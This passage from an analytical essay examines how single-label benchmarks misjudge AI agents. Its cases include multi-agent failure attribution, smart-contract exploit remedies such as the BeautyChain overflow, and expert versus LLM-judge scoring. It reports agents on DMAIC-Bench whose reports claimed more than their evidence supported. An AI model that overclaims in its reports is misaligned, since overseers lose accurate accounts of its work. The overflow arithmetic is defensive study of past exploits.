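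Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced this task with Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. They call an error decisive if correcting it, and letting the run continue correctly from there, would have turned the failure into a success. A run can contain several such errors, so they choose the earliest:

t* = min { t : correcting the error at step t turns failure into success }

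The braces contain all the answers to a case that meet a stated condition for being correct, which we can call the valid set. Taking the minimum keeps one of these answers and discards the rest. This loss is unusually easy to see in the formula because the researchers define the full set before they reduce it.

In practice the annotators followed a somewhat different rule. Under their written guideline, they chose the agent that made the most serious mistake, which need not be the earliest decisive one, and then found the step where that agent made it. If no agent had made an obvious mistake, they still had to choose an agent. They decided by reading the logs and, where necessary, visiting the websites the agents had used.

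Three experts divided the runs among themselves and marked every label they were unsure of, which was 15% to 30% of the labels, depending on the annotator. They discussed the doubtful cases until everyone was persuaded, without using majority votes, and checked a share of each other's work. An agent's accuracy score weights the doubtful labels the same as those the annotators were sure of.

A later benchmark breaks ties differently. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failed runs under the name TraceElephant and labelled the step at which failure became inevitable:

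t* = min { t : every possible continuation after step t fails }

Chen and colleagues also take account of each agent's job. Suppose an agent invents a fact at step 5, and a verifier whose task is to catch such errors misses it at step 7. Who&When's formula gives step 5 as the answer, because correcting the invented fact would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues choose step 7, because the run could still recover until the verifier failed.

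Both choices are defensible, and a developer could prevent the failure by improving either agent. But a checking agent that answered "step 5" for the same run would be marked right on one benchmark and wrong on the other, so part of any difference in scores between the two could come from the tie-breaking rule.

Chen and colleagues report agreement from their first round of labelling, before any discussion, using Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle more than two annotators. Alpha was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step. They call the agreement on steps moderate to substantial, which seems a fairer description of 0.64 than "strong". They also write that they divided the runs evenly among three annotators. Alpha can only be calculated from runs labelled by more than one annotator, and it is unclear how many were.

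After discussion, the annotators all agreed on every final label. This shows that they could agree on how to apply their rule, but a run may still have had more than one step where a correction would have worked.

Annotators are also limited by the logs in Who&When, which contain what each agent wrote but not the instructions and context it received. Chen and colleagues examined all 184 runs and concluded that in at least 21% of them (about 39), a developer could not reliably identify the responsible step from such logs. For instance, if an agent states a false figure, the log may not show whether it invented the figure or received it from somewhere else. The 21% is within the range for the share of labels that the original annotators doubted, but nobody has shown that these are the same cases.

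### Auditing the finished cases

So far, the people checking the labels have mostly been the people who wrote them. In *ICAT*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) brought in outside experts. Their benchmark tests video generators that developers might use to simulate the world for robots. Each of its 909 cases has a starting image, an instruction and a documented consequence. In one case, a robot drops frozen shrimp into hot oil, and the video should show violent splashing.

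A language model wrote the cases from facts that the researchers had extracted from incident reports and safety guidance. Guidance supplied 308 of the 350 extracted records, so the benchmark is based less on actual incidents than its name (Incident-Case-Grounded Adaptive Testing) suggests.

Three certified safety professionals, each with 8 to 15 years of experience, compared 300 finished cases with their sources. They worked independently and did not see how any video generator had performed. A case passed a criterion if at least two of the three approved it.

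| Criterion | Cases that passed, of 300 |
|---|---|
| The image and instruction contain enough information | 278 (92.7%) |
| The expected outcome is physically justified | 273 (91.0%) |
| The stated severity is appropriate | 264 (88.0%) |
| All three criteria | 251 (83.7%) |

Experts found defects in about one case in six, even though the researchers had already screened the sources and images by hand. If the 609 unaudited cases have defects at the same rate, they include about 100 more defective cases.

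Such defects may matter little for ranking systems. When Lai and colleagues removed the 49 flagged cases, no system's average score changed by more than 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the order stayed the same. However, this removed only about a third of the defective cases expected in the whole benchmark. Defects are a greater concern for someone who wants to know why a system failed a particular case, because that case may be defective.

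The experts judged whether the documented outcome was justified, but other outcomes may also have been justified. Lai and colleagues write that a documented consequence is a target supported by evidence, and that the same action need not always lead to it. They also warn that agreement between annotators does not establish that a reference is physically correct. In a separate check, they re-examined 1,385 videos that showed the risky action but scored zero for its outcome. Of these, 117 (8.5%) showed a different hazard that was also plausible.

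An audit like this would suit the benchmarks built from post-mortems. Outside engineers could take a sample of cases, judge whether the reference remedy would have worked, and note any other remedy that occurred to them. Noting other remedies adds little work, since the engineers have to study the incident anyway.

### The case for a single label

Researchers keep using one label per case despite these problems, in large part because labeling takes so much time. Who&When's annotators spent about 84 hours on 184 runs, or roughly 27 minutes per run, to find one step in each. InvariantEval allowed up to 16 hours of combined work for a single guard. Listing every valid guard would take longer, and nobody would know when the list was complete.

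A single label also makes a score easy to reproduce. CyberChainBench compares an agent's function and type with the stored ones, so two laboratories scoring the same output will get the same result. If the reference allows for answers that nobody wrote down in advance, someone has to judge them. Tran and colleagues decided against using a language model for this on CloudIR-Bench because they were concerned that models favour their own answers, lack specialist knowledge of cloud systems and give different scores when asked twice. They use similarity scores instead, which are at least repeatable.

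Requiring one answer is also useful in practice because it tests whether the agent can commit to one. A developer with a broken system has to start somewhere, and a list of 12 possible causes is not much help. Zhang and colleagues' rule of choosing the earliest decisive error gives developers a definite place to start, even when later corrections would also have worked.

The strength of these arguments depends on whether the agent knows the rule that selects the label. CyberChainBench's instructions tell the agent to ask which function it would modify to fix the flaw with a minimal code change. They also define the five types and the boundaries between them. An agent that names a different function has often not followed the instructions, so it is reasonable to mark its answer wrong. The instructions are less helpful when an attack passes through several functions, because the published prompt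 does not mention the lowest common ancestor.

There is usually no such rule for guards. InvariantEval looked for a guard that stops the attack and preserves legitimate use, and on BEC several guards do both. The contract's source code gave FLAMES no basis for preferring a limit on `_value` to a check on the result of the multiplication.

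## Deciding which other remedies count as valid

An evaluator who would accept either of those guards for BEC needs a rule for what else to accept. The rule should require more than plausibility, because plausible fixes often fail. *Do Automated Fixes Truly Mitigate Smart Contract Exploits?* (Bobadilla, Jin and Monperrus, 2025) ran seven automatic repair tools on vulnerable contracts and then attacked the repaired versions. The repairs stopped 29% to 74% of the attacks and did not consistently preserve the contracts' intended behavior.

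### Five conditions

A remedy belongs to the valid set of a case if it meets these conditions:

1. It stops the recorded incident.
2. It stops close variants, meaning attempts that use the same flaw with different inputs or from a different account.
3. It preserves legitimate use of the system.
4. The agent, or whoever the agent advises, has the power to apply it.
5. Choosing it takes only information that was available before the incident.

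Bobadilla and colleagues aimed for the first and third conditions when they wrote the InvariantEval guards. An evaluator who accepts answers that nobody wrote down in advance also needs the other conditions and has to settle some details before scoring.

Attackers adapt, so a guard against a single set of inputs is worth little, and the reference answer has to define how close a "close variant" must be. *Demystifying Invariant Effectiveness for Securing Smart Contracts* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied 23 kinds of guard on contracts hit by 27 real attacks, and tested whether an attacker who knew about a guard could get round it. For the guards selected for this test, the attack became infeasible or unprofitable in 84% of cases. In the other 16%, a small change of plan would have worked. For BEC, the natural definition of a close variant is any call to `batchTransfer` in which the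 multiplication overflows.

"Legitimate use" is harder to define. InvariantEval's guard for Nimbus, a token-trading service, enforces the rule that sets the exchange rate. When Bobadilla and colleagues replayed 862 earlier calls, the guard changed the outcome of 466. Most of those 466 came from ordinary traders, not attackers. The researchers classed them as misuse because the service was never meant to allow such trades. That is reasonable, but an evaluator who defined legitimate use as whatever honest people were doing at the time would have to reject the guard.

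What an agent can do depends on its role and on the date. Before a contract goes live, its programmer can change any line. Afterwards nobody can edit the deployed code, but Chen, Liu and colleagues describe two remaining options. Developers can swap in new code if they designed the contract for upgrades, or they can launch a revised version and send users to it through their website. Other remedies are outside the programmer's control. Lity offers a modified virtual machine that aborts on overflow, but a token's programmer could not make Ethereum adopt it, and only the exchange OKEx could roll back its own trades.

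The last condition guards against hindsight. The overflow in BEC passes easily, because the contract already contained a library to prevent it.

### Sorting the candidates for BeautyChain

The verdicts below are derived from the contract's source code, as copied in Lity's documentation. A replay supports the verdicts for only two of the remedies. *BatchOverflow Bug ERC20* (michielmulders, 2018), posted on GitHub five days after the theft, contains the same function, and its statements match those in Lity's copy.

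| Candidate | Stops the theft | Stops variants | Preserves honest use | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division check: `require(_value <= uint256(-1) / cnt)` | yes | yes | yes | valid |
| Checked multiplication: `uint256(cnt).mul(_value)` | yes | yes | yes | valid |
| Test after multiplying: `require(amount / cnt == _value)` | yes | yes | yes | valid |
| Test after multiplying: `require(amount >= _value)` | yes | yes | yes | valid |
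| Test after multiplying: `require(amount > 0)` | yes | no | yes | fitted to one attack |
| Cap on the value: `require(_value <= totalSupply)` | yes | yes | yes | valid |
| Cap on the value: `require(_value < 2**255)` | yes | no | yes | fitted to one attack |
| Cap on the value: 1,000 BEC | yes | yes | no | too broad |
| Ban on duplicate recipients | no | no | mostly | ineffective |
| Block on the attacker's address | yes | no | yes | fitted to one attack |
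| Removal of `batchTransfer` | yes | yes | no | too broad |

Replays support the first two rows. Of the 43,952 earlier calls that Bobadilla and colleagues collected for BEC, the division check left 43,951 unchanged. The other was inconclusive because the replay allowed more computation than the original call had paid for. *EVMPatch* (2020), which describes a tool for patching contracts automatically, reports a replay for the checked multiplication. It covered 424,229 transactions sent to the BEC contract, including ones that did not call `batchTransfer`, and the patched contract aborted only the attack.

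Whether a test after the multiplication works depends on its exact condition. Requiring `amount` to be above zero stops the recorded theft, where the total wrapped round to exactly 0. But an attacker could name three recipients and a value of (2^256 + 2) / 3, which is a whole number. The true total is then 2^256 + 2, so `amount` becomes 2. Anyone who owns two units, a tiny fraction of one BEC, could then credit each recipient with about 3.9 × 10^76 units.

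Requiring `amount` to be at least `_value` looks just as weak. With three recipients and a value of 2^255, the total wraps round to exactly 2^255 and the call passes the test. It fails at the next step, though. The contract already requires the sender's balance to cover `amount`, and nobody can own 2^255 units when only 7 × 10^27 exist. The same argument covers every other overflow. With at most 20 recipients, the multiplication can overflow only if

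`_value` ≥ 2^256 / 20 ≈ 5.8 × 10^75,

and a call that passes the test needs a balance at least that large.

The cap at the total supply works for the same reason, since 7 × 10^27 is far below 5.8 × 10^75. It doesn't block legitimate transfers, because nobody can send more than the total supply. A cap just below 2^255 fails, because an attacker can name four recipients and a value of 2^254, which makes the total wrap around to 0 again.

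All five valid remedies make the contract accept exactly the same calls, provided that balances never add up to more than the supply. Two of them use conditions that are not logically equivalent to the reference guard. An evaluator would reject these two if they compared only the guards, but accept them if they compared the behaviour of the whole contract.

The ban on duplicate recipients would not have stopped the theft, because the two recipients were different accounts. The NVD entry does not specify this, but the contract's code implies that they must have been. The contract adds each payment to the recipient's balance with SafeMath. If both payments had gone to the same account, the second would have pushed its balance to 2^256, and the checked addition would have aborted the whole transaction.

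Blocking the attacker's address fails the last condition, since nobody knew the address beforehand. The block would also have been easy to evade, because the attack needs no tokens and the attacker could have repeated it from a fresh account.

Removing the function would have worked, but people had called it almost 44,000 times. Customers could still have paid recipients one at a time, so calling the removal "too broad" is a judgement about inconvenience. Calling the 1,000 BEC cap too broad is the same kind of judgement, because a payer can split a large payment. Chen, Liu and colleagues found that in 80% of the cases where guards of this general kind wrongly blocked honest users, the users could get past them by splitting the transaction. An evaluator could reasonably accept a generous cap, but should fix the threshold in advance.

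The contract's owner could also have paused it, which blocks `batchTransfer` along with ordinary transfers. A permanent pause would be far too broad. But if the agent's task was to stop an attack in progress, pausing would be a sensible answer, and the evaluator should judge it by the later transactions it could still have prevented.

### What makes two answers different

The five valid remedies for BEC are not all independent. The third row of the table, for instance, is the checked multiplication written out by hand. Two wordings of one remedy are a problem for the matching rule, which a competent reader or a test of behaviour can solve. An evaluator who reports how many alternatives a case has should count them as one.

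One guard can also work in two places. The EVMPatch researchers put overflow checks into BEC's compiled code, then separately into its source code. Both versions abort the attack. They differ slightly in overhead, adding an average of 83 and 164 units of gas (Ethereum's measure of computation) per transaction. The two versions would count as different answers if a benchmark compared fixes by location, but as the same answer if it compared them by mechanism.

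Sometimes unrelated remedies are each enough. In October 2020 an attacker took about $33.8 million from Harvest Finance, an investment service, by manipulating a market price that it relied on. Chen, Liu and colleagues describe two guards against this. Harvest could have let only ordinary user accounts, not other contracts, call its withdrawal function, or it could have capped the supply of the tokens it issued to depositors at 160 million. The attack raised that supply from about 128 million to 179 million. Neither guard would have blocked any normal transaction in the contract's history.

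The account rule blocks the method itself, because the attack needed a contract to carry out its steps. The cap still allows a smaller attack, though the researchers argue that it would not have earned enough to pay for the price manipulation. The cap therefore meets the condition on variants only if an unprofitable attack counts as stopped.

In other cases no single change is enough. The Parity wallet, a contract that holds money for several owners, had a flaw that let anyone become its sole owner. The fix made two of its set-up functions inaccessible from outside and added a check to a third, `initWallet`, so that nobody could run it twice. If a programmer had protected only `initWallet`, an attacker could still have called `initMultiowned`, one of the other two, directly. An evaluator should record these changes as one valid remedy with several parts, because listing them as alternatives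 would give full credit to an agent that left the wallet open.

Adding an unnecessary check to a valid remedy usually produces another valid remedy, so the valid set can be endless. When counting remedies, it makes sense to include only minimal ones, which fail if the programmer leaves out any part.

### How often developers use other remedies

BEC, Harvest and Parity are chosen examples. *Bridging the Gap* (Salzano, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025) provides something closer to a frequency by comparing the fixes developers make with those researchers recommend. The team searched public GitHub repositories and found 364 changes that repaired a security flaw in a smart contract. Developers used a strategy from the research literature in 221 of these, about 61%, and did something else in the other 143.

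Many of those 143 changes do not show a valid alternative. Three evaluators examined them and judged that 35 introduced a sound approach of more general use. Merging similar approaches left 27 new strategies. The 39% also overstates how far developers depart from the literature, because the researchers counted a recommendation only if it came with example code. Flaws such as predictable random numbers had no such example, so every fix for them counted as outside the literature.

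Arithmetic flaws like BEC's give a fairer comparison. The two strategies in the literature are to use SafeMath or to check the operation with a `require` statement. The checked multiplication uses the first and InvariantEval's guard uses the second, so BEC has more than one textbook fix. Developers had also found eight strategies that were not in the literature.

However, those ten strategies are not all valid for every arithmetic flaw. One developer replaced a subtraction that might go below zero with a function that returns 0 in that case, which let a loop continue where SafeMath would have aborted it. The same approach would not protect BEC, where the theft was possible because the multiplication returned 0 when it overflowed. The evaluator can use the list to find candidate remedies, but still has to check each one against the case.

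Evidence from outside smart contracts is less direct. In *DataTrace*, a benchmark of database failures, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027) insert a single fault into a working database system and ask an agent to find it. In their running example, a dashboard shows revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million because an upstream table supplies the previous day's exchange rates. They score separately whether the agent names the faulty table and whether it looked at enough evidence, which means opening at least half of the items on one accepted path between the fault and the symptom.

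The researchers later counted the shortest routes from a symptom to the fault in the 64 tasks on their leaderboard. Of these, 42 tasks had only one shortest route and 22 had more than one. In seven tasks, an agent could follow a shortest route and still fall below the threshold for evidence. Three of those seven had several shortest routes. The other four had only one, but the accepted path combined evidence from several symptoms, so a single route covered too little of that evidence.

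About a third of the tasks in DataTrace had more than one equally short investigation, even though the researchers planted the fault and had a complete map of the system. These investigations are different routes to one known cause, not different causes or remedies, so DataTrace does not estimate how often incidents have several valid fixes. Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring can give too little credit to valid alternatives, and they leave grading with several accepted paths to future work.

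### Whether the experts' remedy is the best one

Someone could accept all of this and still defend the single reference answer. They could argue that experts choose among the available remedies for good reasons, so the experts' choice is probably the best, and an agent that proposes a different remedy deserves a lower score.

InvariantEval allows a partial test because Bobadilla and colleagues replayed past activity against their own reference guards. Earlier calls were available for 22 of the 28 guards. Five of those 22 guards blocked a total of 969 calls that the researchers themselves classified as legitimate.

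| Case | Earlier calls replayed | Legitimate calls affected |
|---|---|---|
| Yearn yDAI | 93 | 88 |
| Inverse Finance | 49 | 41 |
| QTN | 1,406 | 782 |
| HoppyFrog | 1,949 | 54 |
| grok | 56,847 | 4 |

The guard for Yearn yDAI, an investment fund, allowed only the fund's governance account to call a function named `earn`. All 88 blocked calls came from a bot that ran this function on a schedule as part of the fund's routine operation. If an agent had proposed a guard that also admitted the bot, its answer would have been better than the reference, but an exact comparison would have marked it wrong. The guard for Inverse Finance rejected prices that differed from a benchmark by more than 10%, which sometimes happened in ordinary trading.

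This test is somewhat unfair to the experts, who wrote these guards as outsiders with eight hours per case. But people who know a system well also make mistakes. According to *EVMPatch*, Parity's own developers introduced a new vulnerability while deploying their patched wallet, and attackers exploited that one too.

The reference guard for BEC has no such defect, but it is still hard to defend as the best remedy. Many reviewers would probably prefer the checked multiplication, because the function already relied on SafeMath. A reviewer who wanted the limit visible at the top of the function might prefer the reference guard.

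Experts also differ when asked to rate remedies directly. Salzano and colleagues asked nine specialists (five academics and four from industry) to score each of the 27 new strategies from 1 to 5 for generality, sustainability and effectiveness. The eight arithmetic strategies had average effectiveness scores between 3.67 and 4.22. Individual scores for a strategy typically varied by about a point either way, so nine ratings per strategy are too few to rank the eight reliably.

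The objection does hold when the evaluator states what "best" means. If the instructions ask for the remedy that changes the least code, or the one that blocks the fewest honest payments, an agent whose remedy is worse by that measure has done worse at the task.

### When to give graded credit

A remedy is valid if it meets a threshold, and the best remedy is the highest ranked of those that do. A yes-or-no score suits an evaluator who wants to know what share of an agent's proposals would have worked. It is also right for judging whether a guard stops an attack and its variants. A guard that stops nine of ten variants should fail rather than score 90%, because the attacker can choose the tenth.

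Legitimate use is better suited to graded credit. Under a strict reading of the third condition, the guard for grok, which affected 4 of 56,847 legitimate calls, is as invalid as the guard for Yearn yDAI, which affected 88 of 93. That difference would matter to anyone choosing a guard. An evaluator could require every remedy to stop the attack and its variants, then report the share of legitimate calls it leaves unaffected. This would be more useful to a buyer comparing two agents than a count of passes.

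The credit a partial remedy deserves depends on how the answer is used. If an agent installs its own fix on the Parity wallet and protects only `initWallet`, the money is still exposed and the score should be zero. If it reports the same fix to a developer who then reads the surrounding code, the developer may well find the rest, so some credit is fair.

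## How a single reference answer distorts precision

To work out how much a single reference answer lowers a score, an evaluator needs to know how many of the agent's outputs are valid and how many of the valid ones the reference lists.

### Label coverage

Suppose an agent proposes one remedy for each of 100 incidents, and 80 of the proposals are valid. Its true precision is 80%. In 40 of those 80 cases, the proposal is the remedy that the reference answer lists. Label coverage is the share of an agent's valid outputs that the reference lists, which here is 40 in 80, or 50%. An exact matching rule accepts those 40 proposals and rejects the rest, so measured precision is 40%. In general:

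measured precision = true precision × label coverage

This relation assumes that the listed remedy is valid and that the matching rule accepts that remedy and nothing else. Every match is then a valid output, so the share of outputs that match equals the share that are valid multiplied by the fraction of valid outputs that give the listed remedy.

Coverage cannot exceed 100%, so under these assumptions measured precision is a lower bound on true precision. A measured precision of 40% is compatible with any true precision from 40% to 100%, and narrowing that range requires looking at the outputs that failed to match.

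A matching rule can also miss the listed remedy when an agent words it differently. When Eshghie and colleagues used FLAMES to restore 5,000 human-written conditions, 1,840 of its answers were identical to the originals apart from spacing. A logic checker proved another 386 equivalent. Comparing only the text would have given FLAMES a score of 36.8% instead of 44.5%, rejecting about one in six of the answers that were equivalent to the originals.

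In another 209 cases, FLAMES wrote a stricter condition than the programmer had. For example, one programmer required buyers to pay at least the price of a token, while FLAMES required them to pay exactly the price. Both conditions stop underpayment, but the stricter one also rejects buyers who overpay, so whether it is valid depends on whether overpaying counts as legitimate use.

### Rules that accept wrong answers

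Matching rules can err in the other direction too. Tran and colleagues conceded that on CloudIR-Bench a prediction can resemble the reference text closely and still name the wrong cause. Let *P* be true precision, *c* label coverage, and *f* the share of invalid outputs that the rule accepts. Then:

measured precision = *P* × *c* + (1 − *P*) × *f*

If the rule in the example above accepted a fifth of the 20 invalid proposals, the agent would score 44% instead of 40%.

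The added term raises scores without making them more informative. If two agents have the same *c* and *f*, the difference between their scores is (*c* − *f*) times the difference in their true precision. With coverage of 50% and a rule that accepts 20% of invalid outputs, an agent with a true precision of 90% scores 47%, and one with a true precision of 20% scores 26%. The 70-point gap in true precision shrinks to a 21-point gap in scores.

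### A reversed ranking

Agents can also differ in coverage, which can cause them to be ranked in the wrong order. Suppose two agents each propose one remedy per incident for the same 100 incidents.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and listed | 27 | 48 |
| Valid but not listed | 63 | 12 |
| Invalid | 10 | 40 |
| True precision | 90% | 60% |
| Label coverage | 30% | 80% |
| Score with exact matching | 27% | 48% |
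| Score if the rule also accepts a quarter of invalid outputs | 29.5% | 58% |

Agent A would have prevented 30 more incidents than agent B but scores 21 points lower. Agent A's true precision is 1.5 times agent B's, so agent B scores higher whenever its coverage is more than 1.5 times agent A's. If agent B's coverage is 80%, agent A needs coverage above 53% to score higher.

Loosening the matching rule makes this worse. Agent B has four times as many invalid outputs as agent A, so it gains 10 points while agent A gains 2.5. An evaluator who relaxed the rule to be fair to agent A could put it further behind agent B.

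These numbers are invented, but coverage could differ between agents for ordinary reasons. On BEC, an agent that habitually uses checked arithmetic would never give the listed guard, while one that habitually limits inputs often would. FLAMES learned to fill in `require` conditions, the form most of InvariantEval's reference guards take. An agent that rewrites the faulty line instead could not match those guards. An agent whose training data included the post-mortems would probably have high coverage too, since it could repeat the published fix.

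Developers can also raise coverage without improving the agent. If agent A's developers adjusted its instructions until 60% of its valid answers had the listed form, its score would double to 54%, but the agent would prevent no more incidents than before.

Rankings are more reliable when coverage is likely to be similar, as with two versions of one agent that answer in the same style. The scores may still be far too low, but the better version will usually rank higher.

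### Agents that list several remedies

Suppose an agent proposes the division check, the checked multiplication and a cap at the total supply as remedies for BEC. All three are valid but the reference lists only one, so measured precision is one third while true precision is 100%. Recall is 100% because the agent found the listed remedy. An agent that proposed only the checked multiplication, which the reference omits, would score zero on both measures for an equally good answer.

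The effect is easier to see as an average. Suppose every incident has *n* valid remedies, the reference lists one of them at random, and the agent proposes *k* of them and nothing invalid. The chance that the listed remedy is among the agent's *k* is *k*/*n*, which is its expected recall. Its expected precision is the same figure divided by the number of answers:

(*k*/*n*) ÷ *k* = 1/*n*

Because *k* cancels out, listing more valid remedies raises recall without lowering expected precision. If each incident has three valid remedies and the reference contains only one, an agent that always gives one valid remedy has an expected precision and recall of 33%. An agent that gives all three has the same precision but 100% recall. Real agents also add guesses, which lower precision, but benchmarks such as EVMbench do not penalise false alarms.

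Listing all three remedies in the reference would correct precision for both agents, but the agent that gives one answer would have a recall of 33%. That is too harsh, since one working remedy is enough to prevent the incident. When the reference lists several valid remedies, it makes more sense to count a case as solved if the agent names any of them.

### Three tools on InvariantEval

Coverage could matter a great deal in InvariantEval's comparison of tools. FLAMES proposed guards for all 28 contracts and matched two reference guards, while InvCon and InvCon+ matched none. Bobadilla and colleagues conclude that current tools cannot yet protect against real attacks.

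The count of two in 28 is a form of recall, the share of reference guards that appeared in a tool's output. It doesn't measure how many attacks the tools' guards would have stopped. As with precision, the 7% match rate equals the share of contracts for which FLAMES proposed a working guard, multiplied by the share of those contracts where its proposals included the listed guard. If the second share were one third, FLAMES would have proposed a working guard for about six of the 28 contracts.

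In Eshghie and colleagues' own attack tests, FLAMES's guards stopped 20.4% of attacks. At the same rate, they would stop five or six attacks on InvariantEval, though this is only a rough guess because the two sets of contracts are quite different. More than 20 attacks would still succeed, so the pessimistic conclusion may well be right, even though the match count is only weak evidence for it.

Many of the unmatched guards are probably useless. In one of Eshghie and colleagues' examples, an attacker can withdraw money repeatedly before the contract updates the balance. FLAMES added a condition that withdrawals must be greater than zero, which affects neither honest customers nor the attacker.

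One of the two matches is for APEMAGA, a token with a function that let anyone destroy tokens in someone else's account. The reference guard lets only the account's owner call it. Eshghie and colleagues had already re-run the attack against a contract with FLAMES's guard, and it failed. The other match is for Inverse Finance, whose reference guard disrupted 41 legitimate calls out of the 49 replayed. FLAMES therefore got credit for reproducing a guard that would have blocked most ordinary use. An evaluator who required remedies to preserve legitimate use would count one match instead of two.

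Bobadilla and colleagues did not re-run the attacks because they found the tools' outputs too unspecific. That reason is reasonable for InvCon and InvCon+, which infer general properties from a contract's past transactions. It applies less clearly to FLAMES, which writes complete `require` statements for the start or end of a chosen function. Eshghie and colleagues had inserted such statements and run attacks against them, and Martin Monperrus worked on both papers.

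### Errors in both directions on DMAIC-Bench

Estimating coverage and false acceptance requires experts to judge the same outputs that the matching rule judged. Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *DMAIC-Bench* for AI agents that analyse industrial data. The benchmark does not use post-mortems, although eight of its 15 cases follow the course of real quality-improvement projects.

Its 97 tasks contain points where the agent must decide whether the data justify the next analysis. For example, an agent should check the measuring gauge before it studies a manufacturing process. If the gauge accounts for more than 30% of the variation in the measurements, or cannot distinguish at least five categories, the agent should not rely on later results. The correct decision is "go" when a check passes and "no-go" when it fails, which means the agent should stop or take another route.

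An automatic scorer compares the agent's recorded steps with a reference route. It marks a no-go decision wrong if the agent ran a forbidden analysis, even if the agent left the result out of its report. Three certified quality-control experts then did a blind review of 60 decisions by 11 agents.

| Criterion | No-go correct | Go correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route scoring | 17% (4–33%) | 90% (73–100%) | 73 points |
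| Route scoring, with credit for conduct the experts accepted | 55% (41–71%) | 20 of 20 | 45 points |
| Expert review of the decision | 50% (37–66%) | 75% (59–89%) | 25 points |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, which are wide because there were only 40 no-go and 20 go decisions. The no-go figures are weighted to represent all the no-go points these agents reached.

Route scoring marked 32 of the 40 no-go decisions wrong. This was too harsh in 15 cases, where the agent had withheld the invalid result or used an alternative method that the experts accepted. The scoring was too generous to six reports on go decisions, which followed the correct route but claimed more than the evidence supported.

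The published counts are detailed enough to calculate both terms of the formula. For this purpose, a valid output is a report that did not act on invalid evidence, which is a slightly different expert verdict from the one in the table. About 53% of no-go reports were valid in this sense. The scorer accepted 27.5% of the valid ones and 4.3% of the invalid ones:

0.533 × 0.275 + 0.467 × 0.043 ≈ 0.17

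Where the right answer was to continue, 14 of the 20 reports were valid. The scorer accepted 12 of those 14 and all six invalid reports, 18 in total (90%). It therefore could not detect overclaiming in these cases, and it had low coverage where the right answer was to stop.

Not all of the difference is scoring error, though. The scorer checks what the agent computed, while the experts judged what the report claimed. Peng, Cheng and colleagues stress that these are distinct judgements, not stricter and looser versions of one test. A company might reasonably object to an agent that runs an invalid analysis, even if the agent never reports the result.

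The experts' verdicts are also open to dispute. All three agreed in 51 of the 60 decisions on whether the check had passed, but in only 44 on whether the report asserted a forbidden conclusion. The majority disagreed with the benchmark's label five times. In one case the gauge could distinguish 4.82 categories, just below the threshold of five, and two experts thought the shortfall too small to rule out the analysis.

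In six of the 30 decisions in an earlier review, the scorer had marked the agent wrong, but at least two of the three experts found its conduct acceptable. The researchers then changed the scorer to accept some alternatives, including Welch's test, a standard way to compare two averages when the groups have unequal spread.

Peng, Cheng and colleagues also gave the experts' questionnaire to three language models. Here a model acts as the matching rule, so *c* is now the share of valid outputs that the model accepts. The following shares for the 40 no-go reports come from the study's published error rates, without weighting.

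| Reader | Valid reports accepted | Invalid reports accepted | All reports accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert majority | 100% | 0% | 55% |
| GPT-6-astra | 50% | 0% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 73% | 17% | 48% |
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 77% | 61% | 70% |

The same 40 reports could therefore score 28% or 70%, depending on which model read them. DeepSeek's total is closest to the experts', partly because its two kinds of error cancel out. An evaluator who compared only the totals would not notice that DeepSeek misjudged about a quarter of the valid reports.

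### Three experts on the same runs

The experts on DMAIC-Bench judged decisions against explicit rules. Experts differ more on which step made a team of AI agents fail, which is a more open question. The annotators of Who&When discussed each doubtful run until they agreed on one step, so we can't tell from their labels how much they would have differed without discussion.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces MP-Bench, a benchmark designed to keep such differences visible. Three experts separately annotated the same 289 runs. The researchers hired them through a freelancing website after interviews and trial annotations. Each expert marked every step as correct or incorrect, explained each error and described what the agent should have done. The work took about 346 hours in total.

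Of the steps that at least one expert flagged, all three experts flagged 16.2%, two flagged 27.8%, and only one flagged the remaining 56.1%. Some of this disagreement comes from different ideas of a good strategy. In the researchers' example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first and another accepts starting with code, so they trace the failure to different steps.

MP-Bench keeps all the flagged steps and ranks them by how many experts flagged each one. A language model reads the same log three times, and the researchers rank its answers in the same way. They compare the two rankings with a measure called nDCG, which stands for normalised discounted cumulative gain. Each step in the model's ranking earns a gain that grows with the number of experts who flagged it, and steps lower in the ranking count for less:

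DCG = Σ gain(*i*) / log₂(*i* + 1)

Here *i* is the position in the model's ranking. Dividing by the DCG of the best possible ranking gives a score between 0 and 1. The scores below cover the top five positions and give extra weight to steps that more experts flagged.

| Model | Hand-built agent teams | Automatically generated teams |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.29 | 0.67 |
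| GPT-5.1 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| o3-mini | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

Every model did better than chance, most by a wide margin. The next section covers how consistent the models' answers were between readings.

### Did single labels cause the earlier low scores?

These results look very different from the original Who&When results. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a whole log and asked for the decisive step, it was right in 5.3% of runs by hand-built teams, compared with 4.2% for random guessing. For generated teams it was right in 12.5% of runs, worse than the 19.1% for guessing. The MP-Bench researchers attribute such results to benchmarks that allow only one answer per failure, rather than to a lack of ability in the models.

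The comparison cannot establish that, because too much else changed. MP-Bench uses new logs, although they come from the same two agent frameworks and task collections. It tests different models, which do not include GPT-4o. It replaces the share of exact hits with a ranking measure that gives partial credit, and combines three readings of each log.

The two benchmarks also set different tasks. Who&When requires the one error that decided the outcome, while MP-Bench's experts marked every incorrect action and models are instructed to report every error. If an agent makes a mistake at step 3 and corrects it at step 5, flagging step 3 is right on MP-Bench but wrong on Who&When. Finding mistakes is probably easier than identifying which one decided the outcome.

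A better test keeps the labels fixed and changes something else. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Who&When's original labels and changed only the prompt. The steps in the logs were not numbered, and GPT-4o often named a step beyond the end of the log, so the researchers added step numbers. They then added a short reminder of the rules the human annotators had followed.

| GPT-4o, share of labelled steps found | Hand-built teams | Generated teams |
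|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 4% | 19% |
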